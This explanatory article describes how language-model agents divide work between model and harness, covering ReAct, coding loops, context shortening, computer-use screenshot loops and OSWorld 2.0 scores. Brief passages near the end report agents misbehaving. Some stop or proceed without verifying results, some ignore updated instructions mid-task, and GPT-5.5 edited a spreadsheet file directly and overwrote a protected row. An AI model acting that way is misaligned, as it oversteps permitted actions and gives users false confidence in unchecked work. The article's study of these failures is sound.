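# Tool-call and observation loops in language-model agents, and where they place agency

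## What a language model and a harness each do

A language-model agent is a system that carries out tasks by passing control back and forth between a language model, which produces text, and ordinary software, which acts on some of that text and returns the results. The best-known agents write computer programs. When a user asks Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to fix a bug, the system opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if a test fails, often for many minutes without further input from the user. Other agents operate a web browser or a desktop. Engineers call the software around the model a harness, or sometimes a scaffold.

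A language-model agent has two very different parts, the language model and the harness. Although it is natural to talk about the agent as a single thing that does the work, it helps to look at each part alone before considering them together.

### A single call to the model

A language model works with tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. It takes in a sequence of them, the context, and computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. (Many models accept images in the context as well.) In symbols, the model computes

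P(next token | context; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the very large set of numbers that training has settled.

The software that serves the model generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. It appends the token to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response or reaches a length limit. Programmers usually count the whole response as one model call, although the software may run the model hundreds of times to produce it.

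The caller can often adjust the draw by setting a temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. The same weights and context can therefore produce different text on different runs, because the next token also depends a little on the temperature and the random draw.

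This procedure does not act on anything outside the model. A model trained for tool use may produce a tool call, a structured request to run a command such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. But the request is a string of tokens like any other, and another program must run the command to produce the list.

According to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops. For a second call to take account of the first, the caller has to send the first exchange again.

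*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, describes how each request Codex makes carries the instructions, the tool descriptions and the entire history so far. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The total amount of data sent therefore grows with the square of the number of calls. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry about five million.

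The conversation history is stored outside the model's weights and affects the next output only as part of the context. Some features can obscure this. OpenAI's interface has an option that spares the caller from resending the earlier conversation, though Bolin explains that Codex leaves it off, mainly to keep every request stateless. Providers also cache the computation for an opening stretch of context they have already processed, which saves a good deal of money.

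In the coding agents that people ordinarily use, the model's weights stay fixed for the whole run, meaning one complete attempt at a task. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) presents an exception, a system that can retrain its model. A second language model reviews each completed execution and then either rewrites the harness or updates the weights, so the weights change only between executions.

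### What the harness adds

The harness supplies what a task needs but a single model call lacks. According to Zhu and Cai's (2026) critical review of agent research, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a harness includes at least a system prompt (standing instructions at the head of the context), a set of available actions, a way of encoding observations, a policy for managing the context and a rule for when to stop.

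When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness parses it, checks it and runs it. The call has no effect outside the model until the harness runs it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes a small agent written for teaching. Before running a call, the agent's code checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form, and that any file path lies inside the project folder. It also checks whether the user must approve the call. After running the call, the harness adds the result to the context as an observation and calls the model again.

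The observation may be only part of the tool's result. A test suite, for example, can print thousands of lines. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes harnesses that keep the beginning and end of a long output and move the full text to a file, where a later tool call can fetch it. Trivedy writes for LangChain, a company that sells software for building agents. Somebody's decision about how to trim the output therefore affects what the next model call receives.

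An agent's memory is partly in the context, which serves as working memory during a run, and partly in files. The context window limits the combined length of the context and the response. Bolin writes that when a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Any detail missing from that list is unavailable to the next call unless it is also saved on disk. Raschka's agent keeps two files: a full transcript, which allows a closed session to resume, and a short working summary of the current task, important files and recent notes. Many coding harnesses also load a notes file, which the agent can edit, at the start of every session. A file works as memory only when the harness or a tool call puts its contents back into the context.

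In Codex, the loop stops when the model produces a message to the user and no further tool call. The message is just more tokens, and the run ends because the harness code treats it as the end. Many harnesses also limit time, cost or the number of steps, whatever the model outputs.

A harness can take very little code. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering*. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python containing a loop, a prompt template, a single tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages and two limits. Claude Code, also in the study, has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin marketplace. The developers of mini-SWE-agent report scores on a standard bug-fixing benchmark in the same range as those of far larger systems, but Barbaste and colleagues caution that the figures are self-reported and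 come from different models and dates.

There is no agreed list of a harness's parts. Barbaste and colleagues count seven subsystems. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) count eight components, and they separate sandboxing, which restricts what running code can do, from the rules about what needs approval. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient: a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Taken strictly, the third condition seems to exclude mini-SWE-agent, which simply lets its history grow. Yet Barbaste and colleagues treat mini-SWE-agent as a good example of a minimal harness and say that they adopt de Macedo's core definition. The case is minor, but it suggests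 that even researchers trying to define a harness precisely have not settled what counts as one.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a programmer has a failing test and wants to know why it fails.

The simplest approach is to paste in the error message and ask the model about it. The software sends one context, gets one response and stops. If the response recommends looking at a certain file, the programmer can choose whether to follow that advice.

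Even a chat needs a small harness, which Trivedy describes as a while loop that tracks earlier messages and appends each new user message. With this loop, the programmer can open the recommended file, paste its contents into the conversation and ask again, so information from the world gets back into the context through a person.

In a run with tools, the model outputs a tool call that names a file. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the context and immediately makes the next model call. The programmer may not look at the screen again until there is a finished fix to inspect.

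The weights can be identical in all three cases, and the contexts in the chat and the tool run may be nearly the same if the programmer pastes in each result. The cases differ in who or what carries out the proposed action, brings back the result and starts the next call.

Most people would call only the last of these an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who says roughly that prompting a model once is clearly not an agent, that a system that plans and uses tools over many steps clearly is, and that there is a grey zone between them. Bent requires an agent, at minimum, to have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals over several steps, and maintain an awareness of state that persists between interactions. A bare model does not meet the third requirement. Whether a model with its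 stored history meets it depends on what counts as part of the system.

### Harness, scaffold, agent

The word "harness" predates language models. De Macedo traces it from horse tack to the test harness of software engineering, meaning the scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions, and then to the evaluation harness of machine learning, which runs a system through a set of tasks and scores it. That older sense is still in common use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness", which runs the tests, from the "agent harness (or scaffold)", which lets a model act. Barbaste and colleagues point out that the first wraps an agent and the second wraps a model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) uses "harness" for the testing machinery and "scaffold" for the code on the agent's side. Anyone who reads that a team "changed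 the harness" therefore has to check whether the team changed the agent or the test.

For agents, "scaffold" and "harness" are often synonyms, and Hebbar and colleagues declare them equivalent. Writers who distinguish the terms define them differently. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Barbaste and colleagues use "scaffold" for the structural code, including the loop, and "harness" for the product that ships with that code inside. Gertler and colleagues mention another distinction, in which the scaffold is whatever developers assemble before the run, but they drop it because a working harness keeps rebuilding those materials during the run. They use "harness" for the entire layer around the model, which is the simplest option.

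The word "agent" is even more ambiguous. Bolin writes of "our agent (or 'harness')", meaning the code that queries the model. Raschka likewise introduces the agent as a control loop around the model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where much of this vocabulary originated, an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on a "constructive agent machine", lists several other things that different literatures call an agent, including a managed process and a running configuration.

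Many engineers now define an agent by the formula agent = model + harness. Trivedy, who did most to popularise it, offers it as a personal opinion about the cleanest of many messy ways to divide such a system. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as a definition, and Hugging Face reports that the community usually defines agents this way. It is a good working definition because it reminds people that a model alone does not fix bugs. But it reflects a decision to call the pair an "agent", not an experimental finding.

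The formula is also imprecise. Seong and colleagues count the sampling temperature and the choice of model as part of the harness. Trivedy includes the file system and the browser when they come bundled with the harness, whereas Gertler and colleagues exclude the target environment, such as the code under repair. Zhu and Cai propose four terms instead of two: model, harness, environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also describes users as part of the loop. Companies now train models with particular harnesses in the loop, so the models' weights have partly adapted to the harness's code.

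### The question

If the loop makes the agent, which part of the loop is the agent?

Bent avoids the word "agency" because it can have strong philosophical implications. For this question, it is enough to define agency as selecting actions in pursuit of a goal and revising them in light of what happens. This definition doesn't cover consciousness or moral responsibility.

One view is that the model is the agent, because its weights contain the policy, the rule for choosing the next action from what the system has observed so far. A second is that the harness is the agent, because its code keeps the process running, stores its state, carries out actions, and calls the model along the way. A third is that the agent is a particular model running in a particular harness, and that neither part is an agent alone.

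## How a tool-call loop runs, from ReAct to coding harnesses

All three views describe the same mechanism, so the exact role of each part matters. Most agents still follow the pattern of ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a prompting method from 2022.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from the usual picture of an agent in reinforcement learning. At step t the agent receives an observation, o_t, and its context is everything that has happened so far:

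c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

A policy, π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each possible next action. Ordinarily an action is something the environment responds to, such as a search. Yao and colleagues also let any text count as an action, which they called a thought. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where it can affect later steps, for example by recording which part of the task is finished.

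For the main experiments, the team used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They put worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model further. For questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, they wrote six examples by hand, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations that ends in an answer. The model then had to continue the pattern for a new question. It could take three actions: `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if there was no such page; `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string; and `finish[answer]` ended the run.

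The team tested the method on four benchmarks. HotpotQA contains the multi-page questions just described, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million products. For comparison, the team took the same worked examples and removed the thoughts ("acting only"), the actions and observations ("reasoning only"), or all three ("direct answer").

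| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) | ALFWorld, success (%) | WebShop, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best mix of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

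ReAct scored higher than acting alone on every benchmark, but slightly lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. The best HotpotQA score came from a fixed rule for combining ReAct with reasoning alone. If ReAct had not produced an answer within seven steps, the system took a majority vote over 21 reasoning-only answers.

On ALFWorld, ReAct's 71 and the acting-only 45 are each the best score from six prompts. ReAct averaged 57 across its six, still above the best acting-only result. When the team replaced the free-form thoughts with plain restatements of the current situation and what remained to be done, the best score fell to 53.

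The ReAct researchers read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of the failures with ReAct. But ReAct had its own kind of failure, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It attributes ReAct's success in tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, can hurt performance. If so, the thoughts contribute less to the gains than Yao and colleagues claimed. This criticism doesn't apply to the loop itself, which the acting-only prompts also used.

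### Stopping before the observation

Every worked example in a ReAct prompt contains observations, so after an action the most likely next text is the word "Observation" followed by a plausible result. Unless something interrupts sampling, the model generates the result itself, then the next thought and eventually an answer, without any tool running.

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from its course on agents, shows this happening. The prompt contains a description of a weather tool and a question about the weather in London. In one uninterrupted response, the model, Llama 4 Scout, writes a correct request for the tool, an observation that London is partly cloudy at 12°C, and a final answer repeating that observation.

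The remedy is a stop sequence, a string at which the serving software must cut generation off. With "Observation:" as the stop sequence, the response ends right after the tool request. The programmer's code runs the weather function, pastes the result in after the request and calls the model again. This time the answer is sunny with low temperatures. (The function is a dummy that gives every city the same weather, so neither answer is any use to a Londoner. But the second one did come from the tool.)

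*ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) provides code that runs the method with GPT-3 and relies on the same device. At step i, the code prompts the model to continue from "Thought i:" and stops it at a new line beginning "Observation i:". It splits the text into a thought and an action, carries out the action, and adds the thought, action and result to the prompt. If it cannot find an action in the text, it keeps the first line as the thought and calls the model again for the action alone. If seven steps pass without an answer, the code itself submits `finish[]`, an empty answer.

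LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a function for building agents of this kind, also stops the model's output at "Observation:" by default. Its documentation now warns that it is older and poorly suited to production.

### Structured tool calls

One weakness of the text format is that code has to find the action inside free text. Yao's code counts the times this fails as "bad calls". Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found several ways of handling the problem. SWE-agent has ten parsers to suit the different ways models format their output. AutoCodeRover makes an additional model call to turn a free-text request into a structured one, with up to five attempts.

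Developers have since trained models to produce tool calls in a fixed structure. Yao and colleagues found an early hint that training would help when they trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. On HotpotQA, the trained 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter version.

With structured calls, each request to the model includes a list of tool definitions. Bolin reproduces the one for Codex's shell tool, which has a name, a description and parameters for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Only the command is required. When the model calls the tool, the response contains a separate item with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The harness reads the arguments, runs the command and returns the output under the same identifier, so each result can be matched to its call even when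 there are several calls.

A model trained on this format normally ends its response after the call, so the harness no longer has to check for the word "Observation", but it still has to run the tool.

Codex also keeps ReAct's sequence of thought, action and observation, in a new format. In Bolin's example, the model's response contains a reasoning item before the tool call, and Codex sends both back with the next request, followed by the tool's output.

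### The loop and its two exits

Reduced to essentials, the modern loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool_definitions + user_request
for step in 1..max_steps:
    response = model(context)
    context = context + response
    if response has no tool calls:
        return response               # exit 1: nothing left to run
    for call in response.tool_calls:
        result = run(call)            # output, an error or a refusal
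        context = context + as_text(result, call.id)
return "stopped: budget reached"      # exit 2: a limit in the code
```

Only the third line uses the model. Rombaut classifies seven of the 13 agents, including Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and mini-SWE-agent, as built mainly around this loop. The code differs more than the logic does. Cline, for instance, uses a function that calls itself after each tool call instead of an explicit loop. Among the other six, Agentless runs a fixed series of scripts with no feedback between stages, and two agents explore a tree of alternative actions instead of a single sequence.

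The first exit depends on the form of the response, not on whether the task is done. Bolin points out that the closing message may be a question for the user. The agent may also stop too early. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, quote LangChain's description of an agent that wrote a solution, re-read its code, judged it fine and stopped without running anything. LangChain's engineers changed the harness to require a verification pass before the agent could finish.

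The second way the loop can end is by running out of budget. Yao and colleagues set a limit of seven steps for HotpotQA because more did not help; fewer than 1% of the runs with correct answers used all seven. Coding agents need far more steps. Bolin mentions that Codex can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and Prometheus, another of the agents Rombaut read, allows up to 150 steps just for reproducing a bug. Stopping at the limit can leave the work half done, with only some files edited.

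### Two failing tests

The UT Austin slides divide each step of a coding agent among three layers: the model, the harness and the operating system (or an outside service). In their example, the model is Claude Fable 5, the harness is Claude Code, and the command is `pytest -q`, which runs a Python project's tests. The command prints "2 failed, 14 passed".

Suppose the user has asked the agent to fix two failing tests in a small search program. Both tests run searches with no words in them, one for an empty string and the other for three spaces.

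Before the first model call, the context contains the instructions, the tool definitions, the path of the project folder and the user's request, but no source code or test results. The model produces a tool call for `pytest -q`. The harness parses the call, checks that it is allowed, and has the operating system run pytest as a separate process. Pytest prints its report and exits with status 1, which conventionally signals a failure. The harness adds the report and the status to the context. It treats the failed test as an ordinary result rather than an error.

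This first turn adds two entries to the context, the tool call and the report. The report names the two tests and shows that both crashed on the line of `search.py` that takes the first word of the query. The table follows the run to its end. Each row lists what the context has gained since the previous call, apart from the model's last response. Everything from earlier rows stays in the context.

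| Model call | New in the context | Model's output | Harness | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tools, folder, request | Call: `pytest -q` | Checks and starts the command, collects the report | Runs the tests, exit status 1 |
| 2 | "2 failed, 14 passed", with names and error traces | Call: `cat search.py` | Starts the command, collects the text | Reads the file from disk |
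| 3 | The code in `search.py` | Call: edit the file to return no results when the query is empty | Finds the old text and replaces it | Writes the file to disk |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | Call: `pytest -q` | As in call 1 | Runs the tests, exit status 1 |
| 5 | "1 failed, 15 passed"; the failing query is three spaces | Call: edit the file to remove spaces before the check | Finds the old text and replaces it | Writes the file to disk |
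| 6 | Confirmation of the edit | Call: `pytest -q` | As in call 1 | Runs the tests, exit status 0 |
| 7 | "16 passed" | A message describing the fix, with no tool call | Shows the message and ends the loop | Nothing |

The model ran seven times in response to one user request. The first edit contained a common mistake, because a program does not treat a query of three spaces as empty. The model's weights were the same at calls 3 and 5, but the context at call 5 also contained the first edit and a report that one test still failed, which led to the second edit. With a budget of four model calls, the run would have ended with one bug fixed and one left.

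Coding suits this kind of loop unusually well. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress that code is executable. Unlike an essay draft, it can be run to give an outcome, such as an exit status, that a harness can check and feed back.

In this example, the model edits files indirectly, by calling a tool. A common editing tool takes two strings, the old text and the new text, and the harness replaces an exact match of the old text with the new. If the model gets one character of the old text wrong, the harness finds no match and leaves the file unchanged. Rombaut found versions of this tool in five of the 13 agents, whose developers seem to have arrived at it independently.

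### How Codex assembles its prompt

A production harness puts a lot into the context before the user's request. Bolin explains that to build the first prompt of a conversation, Codex sends OpenAI's server three main fields: the instructions, the tool definitions and a list of input items.

The first input item describes the sandbox around the shell tool, including which folders Codex may write to and when to ask the user for permission. Any developer instructions from the user's configuration file follow, and then project instructions that Codex gathers from several places, with the more specific ones generally later. A short entry then gives the current folder and shell type, and the user's request comes last.

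Every item also has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, in descending order of weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives the project instructions the same role as the user's request, although the user may have neither written nor read them.

The server then builds the model's prompt from all this, starting with its own system message, followed by the tool definitions, the instructions, and the input list. So even the first call's context combines text from OpenAI's server, the Codex developers, whoever wrote the project's instruction files, and the user.

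After each response, Codex adds the new items to the end of the list. If the user switches to another folder or changes the approval settings partway through, Codex appends a new entry and leaves the old one in place, because an edit near the top would make the cached computation for everything after it unusable. Bolin recalls an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next, which prevented it from reusing the cached computation even though the tools were the same.

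### Shortening a long history

In early versions of Codex, the user had to type `/compact` to shorten a long conversation. Codex then sent the conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it, and the summary became the starting point for later turns.

Current versions automatically shorten the conversation through a dedicated service on OpenAI's server, which returns a list containing one encrypted item. Bolin says this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation. Users cannot read it to find out what is missing.

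Rombaut's comparison shows how little agreement there is on shortening:

- mini-SWE-agent does nothing, and crashes when the history no longer fits.
- SWE-agent keeps the first observation and the most recent few, and leaves out those between.
- OpenCode first replaces tool outputs older than the latest 40,000 tokens with markers, and only then asks a model for a summary.
- Gemini CLI has a model write the summary, then makes a further call to check whether anything important was lost.
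- Cline offers shortening as a tool, so the model's output can request it before the limit forces it.

The Prometheus agent avoids the errors of a bad summary by giving each stage of its work a separate message list and clearing some of those lists before a new attempt. However, its developers have to predict which information each stage will need.

Any of these methods could alter the run with the failing tests. Suppose the harness shortens the history after call 4 and the summary records only that the agent "fixed the empty-query crash and one test still fails". The next call receives no error trace, so the model may run pytest again to recover it, which takes another step, or it may guess at the cause.

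### The harness writes the observation

The harness also decides how much of each new result the model receives. In the first turn of the example, a harness that passed on only the last line of the pytest report would supply the number of failures but not their names or traces. One that trimmed the middle of a long report might keep the trace for one failure and drop the other. The model could fetch the missing text with another tool call if the harness marked the cut, but otherwise nothing would indicate that a second trace existed.

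Such limits can be deliberate. AutoCodeRover shows at most three full results for each code search, to save space. Yao and colleagues made their Wikipedia tool weaker than the search systems of the day because they wanted the model to find things by explicit reasoning. This had a drawback, since 23% of the failed ReAct runs they examined came from searches that returned nothing useful.

ReAct's ALFWorld code shows even more clearly how the harness shapes what the model sees. By definition, a thought produces no observation, but the released code sends every output to the game, including thoughts. When the output is a thought, the code replaces the game's reply with "OK." When it is a real move, the code deletes the opening phrase that gives the player's location number and passes on the rest.

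In the version of Agentless for Anthropic's models, the model gets an editing tool, and every call to it returns "File is successfully edited". No file has changed at that point, because the harness collects the calls and applies the edits later. The model therefore gets this reply even for an edit that could never have worked.

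## How a computer-use agent sees and acts through a screen

A computer-use agent operates software as people often do, with a mouse and keyboard. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model requests a click or some typing, and the harness performs that action and takes a new screenshot. Coding agents act mostly through text, with the harness running a command and returning its output.

The model has to locate things in an image. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in October 2024 that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, but that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish instructions for building a screenshot loop, and Google documents much the same loop for Gemini.

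### Clicks as tool calls

OpenAI's *Computer use* lists nine actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, press keys, drag, move the pointer, wait and take a screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17, including one that zooms in on part of the screen and some finer movements, such as pressing the mouse button and releasing it later. A click is a tool call that contains pixel coordinates, such as [512, 742], measured across and down from the top left corner of the screenshot.

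One response can contain several actions, such as clicking a search box, typing text into it, and requesting a screenshot. The harness runs them in order. Anthropic tells developers that if one action fails, the harness should skip the rest and return an error for each skipped action, because the model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work.

A click "fails" here only if the harness cannot perform it, for instance because the coordinates lie outside the display, so a click on an empty patch of the screen succeeds. According to Anthropic's instructions, a short text such as "OK" is enough as the result of a click. The result may therefore show only that the harness sent the click, whereas pytest's exit status in the earlier example showed whether the tests had passed. The model usually needs another screenshot to find out what a click did.

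### Changing one setting

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn off the weekly summary email on a website's settings page. The page has three ticked boxes in a column, for security alerts, the weekly summary and product news, with a Save button underneath. The harness sends a first screenshot with the request. In it, the boxes are all 300 pixels from the left, and 420, 460 and 500 pixels from the top.

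The model responds with a click at [300, 460] and a request for a screenshot. While it is generating this response, a cookie notice loads at the top of the page and pushes everything else down 40 pixels. The click lands on the checkbox for security alerts and unchecks it. The harness returns "OK" and the new screenshot.

The second screenshot shows the notice, an empty box for security alerts at 460, and a ticked box for the weekly summary at 500. No error message explains this, but comparing the two screenshots suggests that the page moved and the click hit the wrong box. The model requests a click at [300, 460] to restore the security alerts, a click at [300, 500] to clear the weekly summary, and another screenshot. The new screenshot shows the boxes as the user wanted them.

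The model then clicks Save. The website displays "Settings saved" for two seconds, but the harness waits three seconds after every action before taking a screenshot, so the next screenshot shows the same page as before, with no message.

The model cannot tell from that picture whether the website stored the change, so it presses F5 to reload the page and requests a screenshot. On the reloaded page, the weekly summary box is empty and the other two are ticked. The model's next response is a message to the user, which ends the run.

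If the first response had contained clicks on both the box and Save, the agent might have switched off the user's security alerts before the model received a screenshot showing the mistake.

### Where a click lands

The click in this example missed because the page moved. The way a harness resizes images can also cause a miss, even when the page stays still.

Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the harness often has to shrink the screenshot. Anthropic's sample code multiplies both sides of the image by

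s = min(1, 1568 / longer side, √(1,150,000 / (width × height)))

For a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, the scale factor s is about 0.88, and the model receives an image of 1330 by 864 pixels. The model's coordinates refer to that image, so the harness has to divide them by s before it moves the pointer.

If the programmer forgets the division, a click meant for about [1364, 795] on the real screen lands at [1200, 700], 164 pixels too far left and 95 too high. The error shrinks towards the top left corner, so clicks there may still work. Anyone watching the pointer would think the model had poor aim, even if it had located the button perfectly in the image it received. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes shrinking screenshots before sending them as the single most effective improvement and one of the simplest.

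Resizing a screenshot also removes detail, so small labels may become illegible. The zoom action, if the developer has implemented it, returns part of the screen at full resolution. Other misclicks come from the model itself, which may choose the wrong one of two similar buttons.

### When the harness captures the screen

A shell command usually ends by itself, and the harness can collect its output at that point. A web page may respond to a click at once, after several seconds or in stages, without a clear end point, so the developer has to choose when to capture the screen next.

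Developers differ in how long they wait after an action before capturing the screen. One of Anthropic's code samples waits half a second after a click. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses a three-second pause after every action. The model can also ask to wait, but the harness determines how that request is handled. Anthropic's wait action includes a duration of up to 300 seconds, while in sample desktop code from OpenAI every wait lasts two seconds. No single delay suits every page. If the delay is too short, the screenshot may show the page before it has responded, which could prompt the model to click again. If it is too long, a brief message may disappear before the screenshot is taken.

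The screen can also change while the model is responding. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to book a hotel room while a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The close button is visible in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the harness clicks. Yuan and colleagues call this a timing failure, because the agent can reason correctly about the screenshot and still miss the button.

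Asking for several actions per response reduces the number of these delays, but the model also receives fewer pictures. When Yuan and colleagues allowed Claude Opus 4.8 to combine actions, it averaged 103 steps per task instead of 190.5 and completed 20.6% of the tasks instead of 18.5%. The difference in completion is about two tasks out of 108, which could be due to chance.

The harness also determines how long old screenshots stay in the context. Each one takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, and a request with more than 20 images must meet a stricter size limit. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and clearing older ones every 25 turns, although it advises against this for its newest models, where removing a screenshot invalidates the model's later reasoning. In the settings example, a harness that kept only the newest screenshot would have removed the evidence that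 the box for security alerts started out ticked. The model might then have mistaken the empty box for the user's choice.

The timing, resolution and history of the screenshots limit what the system can perceive. If a message appears and vanishes between two captures, even a better-trained model could not read it. The model can request a zoom or another screenshot only if the harness offers those actions.

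Perception therefore depends on both the model and the harness, but it does not follow that the harness is part of the agent. Someone watching a car park through a slow security camera also misses whatever happens between frames, and few people would call the camera part of the watcher.

### Which changes the agent caused

Between the first two screenshots in the settings example, a notice appeared and a box became empty. The agent caused only the second change. Screenshots do not show what caused a change, so the model has to infer the cause from what it has learned about web pages, such as that a click toggles a box and that cookie notices load by themselves.

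It may also skip the comparison. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking the result. It suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what the screenshot shows and whether the step succeeded, and try again if it did not. This should catch more mistakes, but it requires more output and more images.

A page may display a change that it has not stored, so an agent that looks carefully at the screen can still be wrong about whether the change was saved. In a demonstration from OpenAI, the agent types a short note into a text editor and saves it, and the harness then reads the file directly to check the result. The program does not start if the note is already in the file, because a note left over from an earlier run would pass the check even if the agent had done nothing.

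Changes that the agent did not cause can matter to its task. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive partway through. In one purchasing task, a chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is busy with a request, and a correction then changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Yuan and colleagues found that agents tended to treat such messages as background noise and continue with the old plan.

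### OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld benchmark consisted of short desktop tasks that took people a median of about two minutes. Zhu and Cai note that the best system in the original study completed fewer than 12.2% of them, while humans completed 72.4%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. For example, the agent might have to assemble an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an old report. Yuan and colleagues host 31 websites for the tasks, including email and banking sites, so that they can reset each site and inspect its final state. Some tasks include a simulated user who answers the agent's questions.

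The benchmark gives two scores. Full completion is the percentage of tasks whose final state passes every check. The partial score gives credit for each check passed, and tasks have an average of 27 checks. Most checks are ordinary code, and a language model's judgements contribute 11.5% of the total score.

In the runs reported below, the model could take up to 500 steps per task and combine actions. The later results come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as it stood in late November 2026. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped develop the benchmark.

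| Model | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI |

The best full-completion score has roughly doubled since June, but the two entries for Claude Opus 5 are a reason for caution. They differ by 13 percentage points despite listing the same effort setting and the same way of combining actions, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. Steel, a site that collects benchmark results, notes that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 have different tasks and grading, which may account for some of the gap.

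Developers have also reported scores for newer models. Steel lists partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also gives a full-completion score of 41.7% for Fable 5.1, but says it modified the tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google used only a subset of the tasks that runs offline. Because of these differences, the figures do not support a ranking. The choice of score also affects comparisons. Epoch AI, a research institute, charts full completion, while Steel ranks by partial score.

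Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agents they tested failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information and submitted work without checking it, and only rarely because they could not work the interface. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which covers shorter tasks, still finds misplaced clicks among the failures. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this benchmark, against 83.4% on OSWorld.

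Computer-use agents do not always use the screen. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its actions on code, files and direct requests to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its actions about equally between these methods and the visible interface. Bypassing the interface can be quick, but in the purchasing task GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

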